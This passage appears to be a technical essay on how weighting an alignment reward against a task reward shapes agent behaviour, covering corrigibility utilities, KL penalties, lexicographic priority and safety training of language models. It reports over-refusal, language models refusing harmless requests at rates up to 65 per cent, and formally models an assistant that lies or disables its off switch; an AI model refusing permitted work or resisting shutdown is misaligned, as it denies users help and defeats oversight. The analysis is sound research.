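| Encounters in which people rewarded the rule | Task-only encounters until half of all copies break the rule | Task-only encounters until the evaluator has probably seen a violation |
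|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

If an agent has a hundred times as much good experience, the reversal takes a hundred times as long, but the first violation takes only about nine times as long to occur. An agent that gives more weight to recent experience is easier to change. If each encounter moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards whatever earned a reward, seven task-only encounters are enough to reverse it, however long its earlier training lasted.

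A fixed linear policy does not have this weakness, because sandbox training does not change its weights. It has its own drawback, but the agent cannot unlearn it. These results apply to an idealised agent that counts its experiences. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, but they do not claim that deployed language models work in the same way.

### Capping the task reward

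A more direct remedy is to limit the task's value, as Armstrong and Levinstein did by putting an upper bound on the agent's goal. If every policy's task value is between $-B$ and $B$, no policy's task advantage can exceed $2B$. If $\delta$ is the smallest alignment gap, any weight above $2B/\delta$ is enough.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies this idea to five utilities at once. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The setting is a version of the off-switch game, in which an assistant can wait for a person's approval, act at once and disable its off switch, or turn itself off. It also sends the person a message. The utilities, in order of importance, are:

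1. deference, which is 1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once or shutting down;
2. switch access, which is 0 if the off switch still works as well as before and as low as −1 if it does not;
3. truthfulness, which is 1 if everything in the message is true and −1 otherwise;
4. low impact, which runs from 0 down to −1 as the assistant changes what is still achievable;
5. task usefulness, which is between $-B$ and $B$.

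The assistant maximises the sum of these utilities with weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \alpha_3 > \alpha_4 > \alpha_5 > 0$. Nayebi shows that it behaves as if the order were strict when the weights also satisfy

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5,$$

where $c$ is the size of the smallest non-zero impact penalty. To see where the first condition comes from, take an assistant that acts at once and make it wait instead. Its deference rises by 2. At worst, its truthfulness falls by 2, its low-impact score by 1 and its task usefulness by $2B$, while switch access cannot get worse. Waiting is better if $2\alpha_1 > 2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$, which is the first condition doubled. The other two come from replacing a lie with a true statement and a high-impact choice with a harmless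 one.

If $B$ is 1 and the smallest impact penalty is 0.1, the modest weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. But if the smallest penalty is 0.001, $\alpha_4$ must exceed 2,000, and the weights above it must be larger still. Capping the task reward therefore doesn't keep the weights small when the alignment gap is small.

In practice, developers would have to train models to estimate these utilities, and the assistant would not find the exact optimum. Nayebi therefore proves a second result, which bounds the probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or takes an action with avoidable impact. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in the learned total and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ the amount by which the assistant falls short of the best possible total. Then

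$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le (\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right),$$

where each $\Delta$ is the least that the total improves when the assistant corrects one of the three faults. With the weights above, these margins are 1, 21 and 0.1, so the bound is about 11 times the combined error. Multiplying the four safety weights by ten raises the margins to 28, 228 and 19, and the bound falls to 0.09 times the combined error.

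Larger weights increase the margins, but they multiply any errors in the learned safety utilities just as fast. If each of the four utilities may be wrong by 0.001, the bound for weights in these proportions levels off at about 34 per cent as the weights grow. Lowering it to 1 per cent would require safety utilities accurate to about 0.00003. The bound also uses the largest error over all possible histories, including those that never came up in training, where a learned model is most likely to be wrong.

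The guarantee is weaker when the game lasts for many rounds. In the worst case, waiting now lowers the rewards in every later round, so each margin must exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest possible reward in one round. That reward includes $\alpha_1$, so at a discount factor of one half or more, raising $\alpha_1$ increases the possible later losses at least as fast as it increases the margin. Nayebi acknowledges this and suggests clipping the rewards. Clipping the task reward alone would not be enough, because the safety weights already make the possible later losses too large. Discount factors in practice are usually well above one half, so the theorem does not cover most real training without further changes. Because the proof assumes the worst case, such an agent might still behave well.

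The bound on failure over $T$ rounds also depends on the length of the game, because it includes the sum of $\gamma^{-t}$ over all the rounds. For ten rounds at a discount factor of 0.4, that sum is about 6,400.

### Penalties that fade to nothing

Nayebi's third condition divides by the smallest non-zero impact penalty, and the proof assumes that the penalty takes only finitely many values. If non-zero penalties can be arbitrarily small, there is no smallest one, and no finite weight satisfies the condition.

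A one-line problem shows what happens then. Suppose the robot can choose how far to cut into the edge of the flower bed, from $a=0$ (not at all) to $a=1$ (all the way). Cutting in by $a$ has a task value of $a$ and an alignment value of $-a^2$. The weighted sum is $a - wa^2$. Setting its derivative, $1-2wa$, to zero gives the best choice for any weight of at least one half:

$$a = \frac{1}{2w}.$$

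This is 0.05 at a weight of 10 and 0.0005 at a weight of 1,000, but it is never zero. The gain is proportional to the distance into the bed, while the penalty grows with the square of that distance, so at any finite weight the gain exceeds the penalty when the distance is short enough. In the threshold formula, the task advantage of $a$ over 0 is $a$ and the alignment gap is $a^2$. Their ratio is $1/a$, which grows without limit as $a$ approaches 0.

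Now let the alignment value be $-a$ instead. The weighted sum is $a(1-w)$, so the best choice is exactly $a = 0$ whenever $w$ exceeds 1. Both penalties are 0 when the robot stays out of the bed and 1 when it cuts all the way in, but their slopes at zero differ. If designers want a smooth penalty for other reasons, they can add a small linear term to it. With an alignment value of $-a^2 - 0.01a$, the robot stays out of the bed completely at any weight of 100 or more.

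The theorem still holds because it assumes finitely many actions. If the robot can change $a$ only in steps of 0.01, the smallest cut has a ratio of 100, and any weight above 100 keeps the robot out of the bed. Steps of 0.001 raise the threshold to 1,000. A designer who approximates a continuous problem with a grid will therefore always find a finite threshold, but it will depend on the grid's step size.

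Whether the remaining violation matters depends on what the rule is for. A cut of 0.0005 is harmless to a flower bed, and designers who can tolerate 0.001 need a weight of only 500. But if the rule forbids taking any money from a client's account, a weight that reduces the theft to a small amount still leaves the rule broken.

### Staying close to a reference model

The penalty that keeps a fine-tuned language model near its starting point, the reference model, usually measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the trained model gives an answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ and the reference model gives it with probability $\pi_0(y)$, then

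$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The weighted reward is $R(y) = r_T(y) + w\,r_A(y)$. The developers maximise the expected value of $R$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

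with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms gives

$$E_\pi[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on the trained model, and it is best when the divergence is zero. The optimal model is therefore $\pi^*$.

Now compare a violating answer with an acceptable one. Suppose the violation scores $g$ more on the task and $h$ less on alignment. Dividing one probability by the other removes $Z$ and leaves

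$$\text{odds of a violation} = \text{reference odds} \times e^{(g-wh)/\beta}.$$

The odds shrink exponentially as $w$ grows but stay above zero at every finite weight, unless they were zero in the reference model. Suppose the reference model violates the rule in 1 per cent of its answers, $g$ and $h$ are both 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A model that gives a billion answers would then produce, on average, the following numbers of violations.

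| Alignment weight | Expected violations per billion answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69 million |
| 1 | 10 million |
| 3 | 185,000 |
| 5 | 3,400 |
| 10 | 0.15 |

The divergence penalty always keeps the probability of a violation above zero in the best model. Allowing a violation with a very small probability $p$ lowers the expected reward in proportion to $p$, but it also brings the model closer to the reference, which reduces the divergence by roughly $p\ln(1/p)$. When $p$ is small enough, this reduction outweighs the lost reward. The 2021 theorem does not contradict this, because it is about the policy that maximises the weighted sum alone.

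An exponential decline is good enough for many purposes. In this example, each thousandfold reduction in violations takes only about 3.5 more units of weight. The result is much less reassuring when the alignment reward barely separates the two answers. If $h$ is 0.01 instead of 1, each extra unit of weight reduces the odds of a violation by only 2 per cent. A growing task gain also offsets the effect of the weight, as in the fixed linear policy that Brennan and colleagues study. Their formula is the same as this one when the reference model gives both actions equal probability.

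### Why strict priority does not fit on one scale

In the cases so far, the weight failed because of particular rewards or a particular training objective. There is also a general reason why a weighted sum cannot express strict priority, the rule that any gain in alignment outranks every gain in the task. It comes from expected utility theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern gave axioms for in the 1940s.

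Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It gives four conditions under which a person's preferences amount to maximising the expected value of a single number. First, the person must be able to compare any two lotteries. Second, if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ is at least as good as $r$, then $p$ must be at least as good as $r$. Third, mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, must not change which is better. The fourth condition, the continuity axiom, is that if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ is at least as good as $r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ must be exactly as good as $q$.

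Strict priority breaks the continuity axiom. Let $p$ be a safe delivery, $q$ a safe trip without a delivery, and $r$ a trip on which the robot kills someone. For someone who puts safety strictly first, any mixture of $p$ and $r$ with a chance of $r$, however small, is worse than $q$. With no chance of $r$, the mixture is $p$, which is better than $q$. So no mixture is exactly as good as $q$, although the axiom requires that one exist.

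With any finite weight, a weighted sum makes the robot accept some risk of killing someone to make a delivery. If a safe delivery has a utility of 1, no delivery has 0, and a death has $-w$, then a delivery with a probability $\epsilon$ of killing someone has an expected utility of $(1-\epsilon) - \epsilon w$. This is positive whenever $\epsilon$ is below $1/(1+w)$. At a weight of a million, the robot prefers a delivery with a one-in-two-million chance of a death to no delivery. A larger finite weight lowers the risk it accepts, but never to zero.

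In 1954 Hausner worked out what remains when preferences satisfy the other three conditions but not continuity. Such preferences still amount to maximising expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers in order of importance. To compare two lotteries, one looks at the first number and moves on to the next only if there is a tie. This is a lexicographic order, the rule that dictionaries use for words. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extended the theorem to agents that make a sequence of decisions. They add the assumption that past events do not affect how the agent ranks possible futures, except for events that end the process and make every future equally good. The value of an event $e$ followed by a future $\tau$ is then

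$$u(e\cdot\tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\,u(\tau).$$

This equation has the same form as the ordinary one for discounted reward, except that $u$ and $r$ are lists of numbers and the discount factor is a matrix $\Gamma$. The matrix lets a more important number affect a less important one, but never the reverse. It can also discount each number at its own rate, so a flood far in the future could keep its importance while future task rewards count for less.

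Hausner's theorem leaves open how many numbers the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two are enough if there is one kind of disaster and any nonzero chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. The first number is minus the probability of disaster, and the second is the expected reward. For the robot at the driveway, the first number is −0.000001 if it crosses and 0 if it does not, so not crossing is better however much the time saved is worth.

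Even without chance, no single score can give alignment strict priority over task value if each can be any number from 0 to 1. Suppose such a score existed. At each alignment level, the score would be higher for a task value of 1 than for a task value of 0, so each level would take up an interval of scores. These intervals could not overlap, because every score at a higher alignment level must exceed every score at a lower one. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But this is impossible, because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1, and so more alignment levels, than there are fractions.

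Neither argument contradicts the finite theorem. Finitely many deterministic policies have only finitely many levels of risk, so a finite weight can be large enough that the gap between the lowest level and the next outweighs any gain in task reward. Shakerinava and colleagues want preferences that hold in any environment, and they acknowledge that simpler single-number rewards may be enough for the task when the environment is known and fixed. They also note that cases where two goals cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

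### Is reward enough?

These results help settle part of a well-known dispute. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its abilities can arise from maximising a reward in a rich enough environment. They define the reward as a single number at each step and argue that it can represent many kinds of goals, including "weighted combinations of objectives". In one example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might learn to use tools, persuade people to help or set up a company in order to collect more. Silver and colleagues regard learning with several objectives as a special case whose solutions do not usually carry over to other problems.

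Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that several objectives are the general case, since a single reward is a list with one entry. They objected that weighted sums cannot reach some policies on the Pareto front and that no single number can represent a lexicographic order. They also thought the pebble collector was dangerously similar to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent agent that uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They were concerned that a paper calling for artificial general intelligence did not mention safety. Their later summary, *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023), adds that even if one reward is enough to produce general intelligence, it is not enough to align that intelligence with people.

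The objection about the Pareto front is correct for weighted sums, as the robot's corner route showed. But it does not matter to a designer who wants alignment to come first, because in a finite environment a weighted sum can reach any aligned-optimal policy. The objection also does not apply to single rewards in general. A reward of −1 for every step that departs from the corner route, and 0 otherwise, makes that route optimal. Silver and colleagues likewise note that a reward chosen for the purpose can in principle produce any behaviour. However, the designer must already know which behaviour to reward.

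The objection about lexicographic order is correct for preferences over all possible lotteries. In a fixed, finite environment, however, a large enough weight selects the same policy as strict priority would, so Silver and colleagues have the stronger argument there, at least about what a single reward can represent. But they expect general intelligence to emerge in environments as rich as the natural world. The theorem helps least in those environments, because nobody can list the available policies, harms may be arbitrarily rare, and the number of pebbles has no obvious limit.

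Designers also need a practical way to find the weight. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley discuss an agent with a main objective and one or more alignment objectives. They report that in their work on side effects, tuning an agent with a single reward until it was safe could take much longer than tuning one with separate rewards. The finite theorem gives this some support, since the algorithm that computes a sufficient weight has to keep the task and alignment values separate until the last step, even though the designer may then combine them into one reward.

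Some of the disagreement is about when to add the rewards up. Nayebi's assistant has five separate utilities and still maximises their sum. The multi-objective agents that Vamplew and colleagues recommend also reduce several values to one before they act, but they learn each value separately first. Such an agent can learn in advance which policies would be best under different priorities and switch between them when people change their minds, whereas an agent that has only received the sum has to learn again from a new reward. Vamplew and colleagues accept that learning the values separately generally takes more computing power, and that the difference grows with the number of objectives.

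## What a dominant alignment reward costs in useful behaviour

If the robot never has accidents, going round the bed protects the flowers as well as waiting at the gate does, and it also delivers the parcel. Suppose instead that on one trip in 1,000 a wheel slips as the robot goes round, and the robot crushes a square of flowers. Going round then has an alignment value of −0.001 and waiting still has 0, so waiting becomes the aligned-optimal policy. Going round is worth 28 more on the task, so the robot keeps delivering parcels up to an alignment weight of 28/0.001, or 28,000. At any larger weight, the 2021 theorem guarantees that it will stay at the gate.

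### When the best policy is to do nothing

A task advantage of $t$ outweighs an alignment gap only if the gap is smaller than $t/w$. As $w$ grows, the task reward therefore affects the choice only between policies whose alignment values are almost equal. At a weight of a million, the robot will deliver a parcel only if the trip has less than about a 1-in-36,000 chance of crushing a square. If every useful action carries more risk than that, the best policy is to do nothing.

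Designers can avoid this by counting the harm that inaction causes. If the parcels contain medicine and each missed delivery has an alignment penalty of 0.01, waiting scores −0.01 on alignment and going round scores −0.001, so a large weight favours delivery. But the designers would need a penalty like this for every job they want done, and some delays harm nobody. A late birthday card would carry no penalty for harm, so the robot would still leave it at the gate.

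The same problem affects penalties for side effects. In 2019 Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing what it could still achieve. The agent estimates how well it could do on $n$ other goals, and its penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is, in one version,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

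where $Q_i$ is the reward it could still collect on goal $i$ and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. A robot that smashes a vase can no longer do well on goals that need the vase, so the penalty covers damage that nobody thought to list. Doing nothing has a penalty of exactly zero, while nearly every useful action changes something.

Suppose that knocking over the vase saves 1 point of task reward and adds 2 to the penalty. A careful delivery earns 28 more points of task reward than waiting, but has a penalty of 0.7 because a robot with its arms full can do less. The robot knocks over the vase at weights below 0.5, delivers carefully between 0.5 and 40, and waits above 40. A designer who doesn't know these numbers can start with a weight so large that the robot does nothing, then lower it until the robot begins to work. In this example, the robot begins delivering carefully when the weight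 falls below 40.

### A case with no good weight

This search can also fail because no weight produces the desired behaviour. Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry blood to the operating theatre, but forbids it from taking a shortcut through the children's playroom on other errands. Each blood delivery is worth 10 and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision with someone. The shortcut saves time worth 1 and has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a collision. With an alignment reward of −1 per collision, the robot avoids the shortcut only if $w$ is above 1/0.00001, or 100,000, but it carries the blood only if $w$ is below 10/0.001, or 10,000.

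| Alignment weight | Sum for the shortcut | Sum for the blood delivery | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.95 | 5 | Both |
| 50,000 | 0.5 | −40 | Only the shortcut |
| 200,000 | −1 | −190 | Neither |

When the alignment weight is between 10,000 and 100,000, the robot does the opposite of what the hospital wants. If a designer lowered the weight from a very large value, the first change they would see is the robot taking the forbidden shortcut.

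The hospital may seem inconsistent in accepting the blood delivery's risk but not the shortcut's, since the shortcut brings ten times as much benefit per collision. It might answer that adults in the corridors know about the robot and can watch for it, while it promised parents that no robot would enter the playroom. If so, a collision in the playroom is a worse violation and should have a larger penalty. With a penalty of 100 there, any weight between 1,000 and 10,000 gives the right behaviour. The larger penalty fixes the alignment reward, but only because the designers knew which risks the hospital considered worse.

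### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Moral philosophers have a similar problem with absolute prohibitions, which forbid a kind of act however much good it would do. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask how such a prohibition applies when nobody is sure whether an act is of the forbidden kind. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Nobody is sure whether the skier means to kill them or is an innocent person unaware of the danger.

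*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers three answers to the question of when an absolute prohibition applies to an act that might be of the forbidden kind, and finds a problem with each. One answer is that any chance of being the forbidden kind makes an act wrong. But nearly every act has some chance of breaking a forgotten promise, so an absolute prohibition on breaking promises would rule out almost every act. Another is that the prohibition applies only when the agent is certain the act is of the forbidden kind. People are almost never certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply.

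The remaining answer is to forbid shooting when the chance that the skier is innocent exceeds a threshold, say 5 per cent. Suppose two skiers on separate slopes each threaten ten people, and each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible, whatever happens to the other. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is $1-0.96^2$, or about 7.8 per cent, so shooting both is forbidden. Huemer finds it hard to accept that two acts could be wrong together if each is right whether or not the other is done.

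Some absolutists limit the prohibition to intentional harm, since people may know their own intentions. Huemer doubts that anyone can be completely certain even of these. The limit also doesn't help with the skier, because whoever shoots certainly intends harm, and the doubt is about whether the skier is innocent.

An agent that gives alignment strict priority comes closest to the answer that forbids any risk. But it chooses the policy with the least risk, so it always has something it may do, though a one-in-a-billion difference in risk can decide what that is. An agent with a finite weight avoids the paradox of the two skiers. If two acts don't affect each other and each has a positive weighted sum, doing both also has a positive sum. But a finite weight means the prohibition is not absolute, because a large enough benefit can justify any violation.

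In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the threshold by arguing that moral constraints protect individual people, each of whom has a claim against being harmed. On this view, the relevant probability is each skier's own chance of being innocent, which is 4 per cent however many skiers there are. The 7.8 per cent chance that at least one of the two is innocent gives nobody a claim, because it is not either skier's own chance.

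Their reply matters for agents that act many times. Suppose a delivery robot makes a million trips, each with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone. If it passes a different person every time, nobody faces a risk above one in a million. If it passes the same child every time, that child has a 63 per cent chance of being hit at least once. The expected number of collisions is one in both cases, so a weighted sum scores them equally, while a limit on the risk to each person allows only the first. The reply is harder to accept for large institutions. Huemer points out that a court system that convicts on anything less than certainty will almost surely punish some innocent people, even if the evidence against each defendant is strong.

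### Compromises that no weight selects

So far the choice has been between acting and not acting. Designers often want an option in between, such as the robot's route over the corner of the bed, but an agent that maximizes a weighted sum may never choose it. Suppose an agent recommends drug doses. The task value measures the benefit to the patient, and the alignment value measures side effects.

| Policy | $V_T$ | $V_A$ | Sum, $w=0.8$ | Sum, $w=1$ | Sum, $w=1.2$ |
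|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full dose | 10 | −10 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| B: half dose | 4 | −5 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| C: no drug | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The half dose scores higher than the full dose only when $w$ is above 1.2, and higher than no drug only when $w$ is below 0.8. No weight meets both conditions, so the half dose is never optimal, and the optimum switches from the full dose to no drug at $w = 1$. This is because the half dose has half the side effects of the full dose but less than half the benefit. If its benefit were 6, it would be optimal at every weight between 0.8 and 1.2.

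A defender of the weighted sum can reply that B should lose because a coin toss does better on average, as it did against the corner route. An agent that gives each patient the full dose on heads and nothing on tails averages (5, −5), while the half dose gives (4, −5).

But no patient receives the average, because under the coin toss half have side effects of 10 and the other half go untreated. If side effects of 5 are unpleasant and side effects of 10 can be fatal, doctors will prefer the half dose. The designers would also have to set the odds of the coin toss themselves, because at a weight of exactly 1, every mixture of A and C has a weighted sum of zero, including A alone and C alone.

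The defender can reply that the alignment reward wrongly treated one severe reaction as equal to two mild ones. Squaring the side effects for each patient changes the alignment values to −100, −25 and 0. The half dose is then optimal at any weight between 0.08 and 0.16, and the coin toss scores −50 on alignment, twice as bad as the half dose. So a weighted sum can reach this compromise if the designers know how harm grows with severity. But in a longer task they would have to square the total harm of each episode, so the reward would no longer be a sum of rewards for each step.

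Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a mathematical example in which the choice is continuous. They minimise losses instead of maximising rewards. The agent picks a number $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, the task loss is $\cos x$, and the violation is $\sin x$. Suppose the violation must be no more than 0.5. The best permitted choice is $x=\pi/6$, where the task loss is 0.87. A designer who uses a weighted sum minimises

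$$\cos x + c\,\sin x$$

for some fixed coefficient $c$. If $c$ is below 1, the best choice is $x=\pi/2$, where the task loss is zero and the violation is 1, twice the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the best choice is $x=0$, where there is no violation and the task loss is as large as it can be. At exactly 1 these two tie. No coefficient gives $\pi/6$.

In convex problems, which are better behaved, some coefficient makes the constrained solution optimal for the sum. The formula for that coefficient gives 0.58 here. With it, the choice the designer wants, $x=\pi/6$, is the worst in the whole range, with a sum of 1.15 compared with 1 at $x=0$ and 0.58 at $x=\pi/2$.

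A coin toss between the two ends would again do better, with an average violation and an average task loss of 0.5 each. But many requirements apply to a single finished product. For example, Ramirez and colleagues mention models that must fit within a device's memory. A company cannot meet that limit by shipping one model that is too big and another that is smaller than necessary.

Ramirez and colleagues also trained a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. Of the 20 coefficients they tried, spanning six orders of magnitude, the 14 smallest produced averages of 54 per cent or less and the six largest produced 75 per cent or more. The coefficient that came closest to the target gave an accuracy of 74 per cent, while a method that adjusts the coefficient during training met the target with an accuracy of 84 per cent. They acknowledge that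 a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient between those they tried. Unlike the cosine example, which shows that there may be no good coefficient, this experiment therefore shows only that one can be hard to find.

Their other objection is about accountability. If a company has promised that its model will produce no unsafe answers, relaxing that limit is a visible change. Lowering a coefficient has the same effect but looks like routine tuning. They accept that fixed penalties suit preferences that people are willing to trade off, and that hard limits can be difficult to train for.

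In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) measured how many compromises different learners find. In their first test, a submarine chooses among treasures that are worth more the farther away they are, and loses a point for every step. There are ten Pareto-optimal solutions, arranged so that a weighted sum favours the extremes. Shah and Jeewa trained agents with 11 different weightings and averaged the results over ten trials.

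| Method | Pareto-optimal solutions found, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 |
| Chebyshev function, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point | 3 |
| Pareto Q-learning, which learns many value vectors at once | 9 |

The weighted sum found only two of the ten solutions, both at the extremes. Hypervolume, a common summary measure of how much of the space of outcomes the solutions cover, barely reflects the loss of the other eight, since the weighted sum still scored 97 per cent of the maximum.

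The weighted sum compared better in the second test, where the agent had to collect three kinds of object in a larger environment. It scored a hypervolume of 71, compared with 49 for the Chebyshev function. Pareto Q-learning could not handle that many states. A weighted sum can always reach the aligned extreme, so these results matter mainly to designers who find that the extreme gives up too much useful behaviour and hope to get something milder by lowering the weight.

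### Refusals in language models

A language model that refuses to answer rarely breaks a safety rule, so refusing earns full reward when the reward measures only safety. When a model refuses harmless requests, researchers call it over-refusal. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a model that refused to explain how to beat one's wife at checkers. The model had been trained on examples of reasoning from written safety rules, and it connected the question with the rule against harassment.

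Even mild pressure towards safety can make a model refuse more harmless requests. When Wang and colleagues added one sentence about following the rules to the instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, its safety score on harmful requests rose from 69 to 84 per cent, but its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 5 to 13 per cent.

*SAVeR2* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of safety training on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. It tested whether the trained models refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

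| Training | Safety score on harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 52% | 5% |
| SafeChain | 59% | 2% |
| STAR-1 | 94% | 35% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 97% | 65% |
| SAVeR2 without harmless examples | 99% | 48% |
| SAVeR2 with harmless examples | 96% | 22% |

The methods differ in their data and algorithms, so the table doesn't show the effect of raising a single weight. It does show that a high safety score alone is a poor guide to how useful a model is. The last two rows show the effect of adding harmless requests to the training and rewarding the model for recognising and answering them. This halved refusals and lowered the safety score by 3 points, but the model still refused more than four times as often as the original.

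Wang and colleagues also reward answering. For a harmful request, the model earns 1.5 for a safe response. For a harmless request that looks suspicious, it earns 0.5 for being safe and another 1 for answering, so refusing earns a third of the full reward. The model can also choose to look up a list of 107 safety rules instead of having to memorise them. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 99 per cent on safety and refused 4.3 per cent of harmless requests, slightly fewer than before training.

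That average covers five sets of test questions. Refusals fell on only one of them, from 15 to 5 per cent, and Wang and colleagues had taken their harmless training requests from the same family of questions. On the other four sets, the trained model refused slightly more often than the original. The classifier that graded the tests had also supplied the training rewards. Even so, the method avoided most of the refusals that other safety training caused, including on the four sets the model was not trained for.

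In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues found that a small penalty can change behaviour suddenly. The model had begun to look up the rules more often than necessary, so they deducted 0.1 from its reward whenever it did so for a harmless request. They hoped it would look them up only when it needed to, but the result was extreme, as with the drug doses. Within 50 training steps, the model had stopped looking up the rules for harmless requests altogether.

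### Lost reasoning ability

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 65.5 on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge before safety training. SAVeR2 lowered this average to 64.8, and five other methods lowered it to between 60.0 and 63.5. Some individual differences amount to only a few problems. The largest drop on a 30-problem mathematics test was from 17 correct answers to 14.

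SAVeR2 reduces the tax by changing the updates to the model during training. At each step, the algorithm computes one direction of change that would improve safety, $g_s$, and another that would improve reasoning, $g_r$. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s\cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

For example, if $g_r$ is (1, 0) and $g_s$ is (−1, 2), the corrected safety update is (0, 2). This update still improves safety and, for a small enough step, leaves reasoning almost unchanged. When Sun and colleagues left out this correction, the score on one mathematics test was 90.6 instead of 93.1.

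This method gives reasoning priority over safety when the two conflict, whereas a large alignment weight is meant to do the reverse. Safety did not suffer in these experiments, and the model trained with the correction scored higher on most of the safety tests. But the method offers no guarantee when every safe policy reasons less well. It also did not completely prevent the loss of capability. When Sun and colleagues applied it to DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, the score on a test of general knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

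Wang and colleagues also found that their 8-billion-parameter model did worse on general reasoning tests after training, although the method largely solved the refusal problem. Before training, the model averaged 83.2 with access to the rules. After training, it averaged 80.8.

In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the weight directly, training models for helpfulness and harmlessness with weights that added up to 1 and ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. At high harmlessness weights, the methods that scored best on harmlessness usually lost a lot of helpfulness. Chen and colleagues' own method adjusts each update to improve the less important objective too where possible, but limits the adjustment so that the chosen weights still matter. At these weights it was slightly less harmless than the other methods and much more helpful. But a judge model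 told to put harmlessness first preferred some of the other methods at these weights, and in one comparison it chose Chen and colleagues' model 43 per cent of the time.

Part of the loss in usefulness can come from the safety reward itself. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) argue that many safety classifiers make poor rewards because their scores are badly calibrated. In a calibrated model, 80 per cent of the answers that score 0.8 are acceptable. If borderline answers score almost as badly as dangerous ones, training can push the model towards refusing anything doubtful. Jiang and colleagues trained a reward model to distinguish degrees of severity and multiplied its score by a helpfulness score, so an answer that scores close to zero on either measure gets almost no reward.

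Jiang and colleagues then trained the same language model with different safety rewards. Under the safety policy for a language-learning service, training with a general-purpose model as the safety judge gave a safety score of 0.93 and a helpfulness score of 3.0. Training with the new reward model gave 0.83 and 4.7. They count this as an improvement because the combined score rose from 2.8 to 3.9, though a designer who puts safety first would keep the safer, less helpful model.

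## What training does with a large weight

The 2021 theorem is about the policy with the highest weighted sum. A training algorithm has to find that policy by trial and error, starting from whatever the agent does at first. The usual algorithms for large models follow a policy gradient. They let the agent make several attempts, score each one, and change the agent so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. The size of each change depends on the attempt's advantage, which is its score minus the average score. For a weighted sum, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

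$$(r_{T,i} - \bar r_T) + w\,(r_{A,i} - \bar r_A),$$

where a bar marks an average over the attempts.

The weight multiplies only the difference between an attempt's alignment reward and the average. If all attempts have the same alignment reward, this difference is zero and the weight has no effect. That happens when no attempt breaks the rule, or when every attempt breaks it equally badly. Suppose the robot crushes the same four squares of flowers on every trip. A weight of a million takes four million off each score and four million off the average, so the robot learns nothing about avoiding the flowers. It still learns from the task reward, so training makes its trips faster while it continues to crush the flowers.

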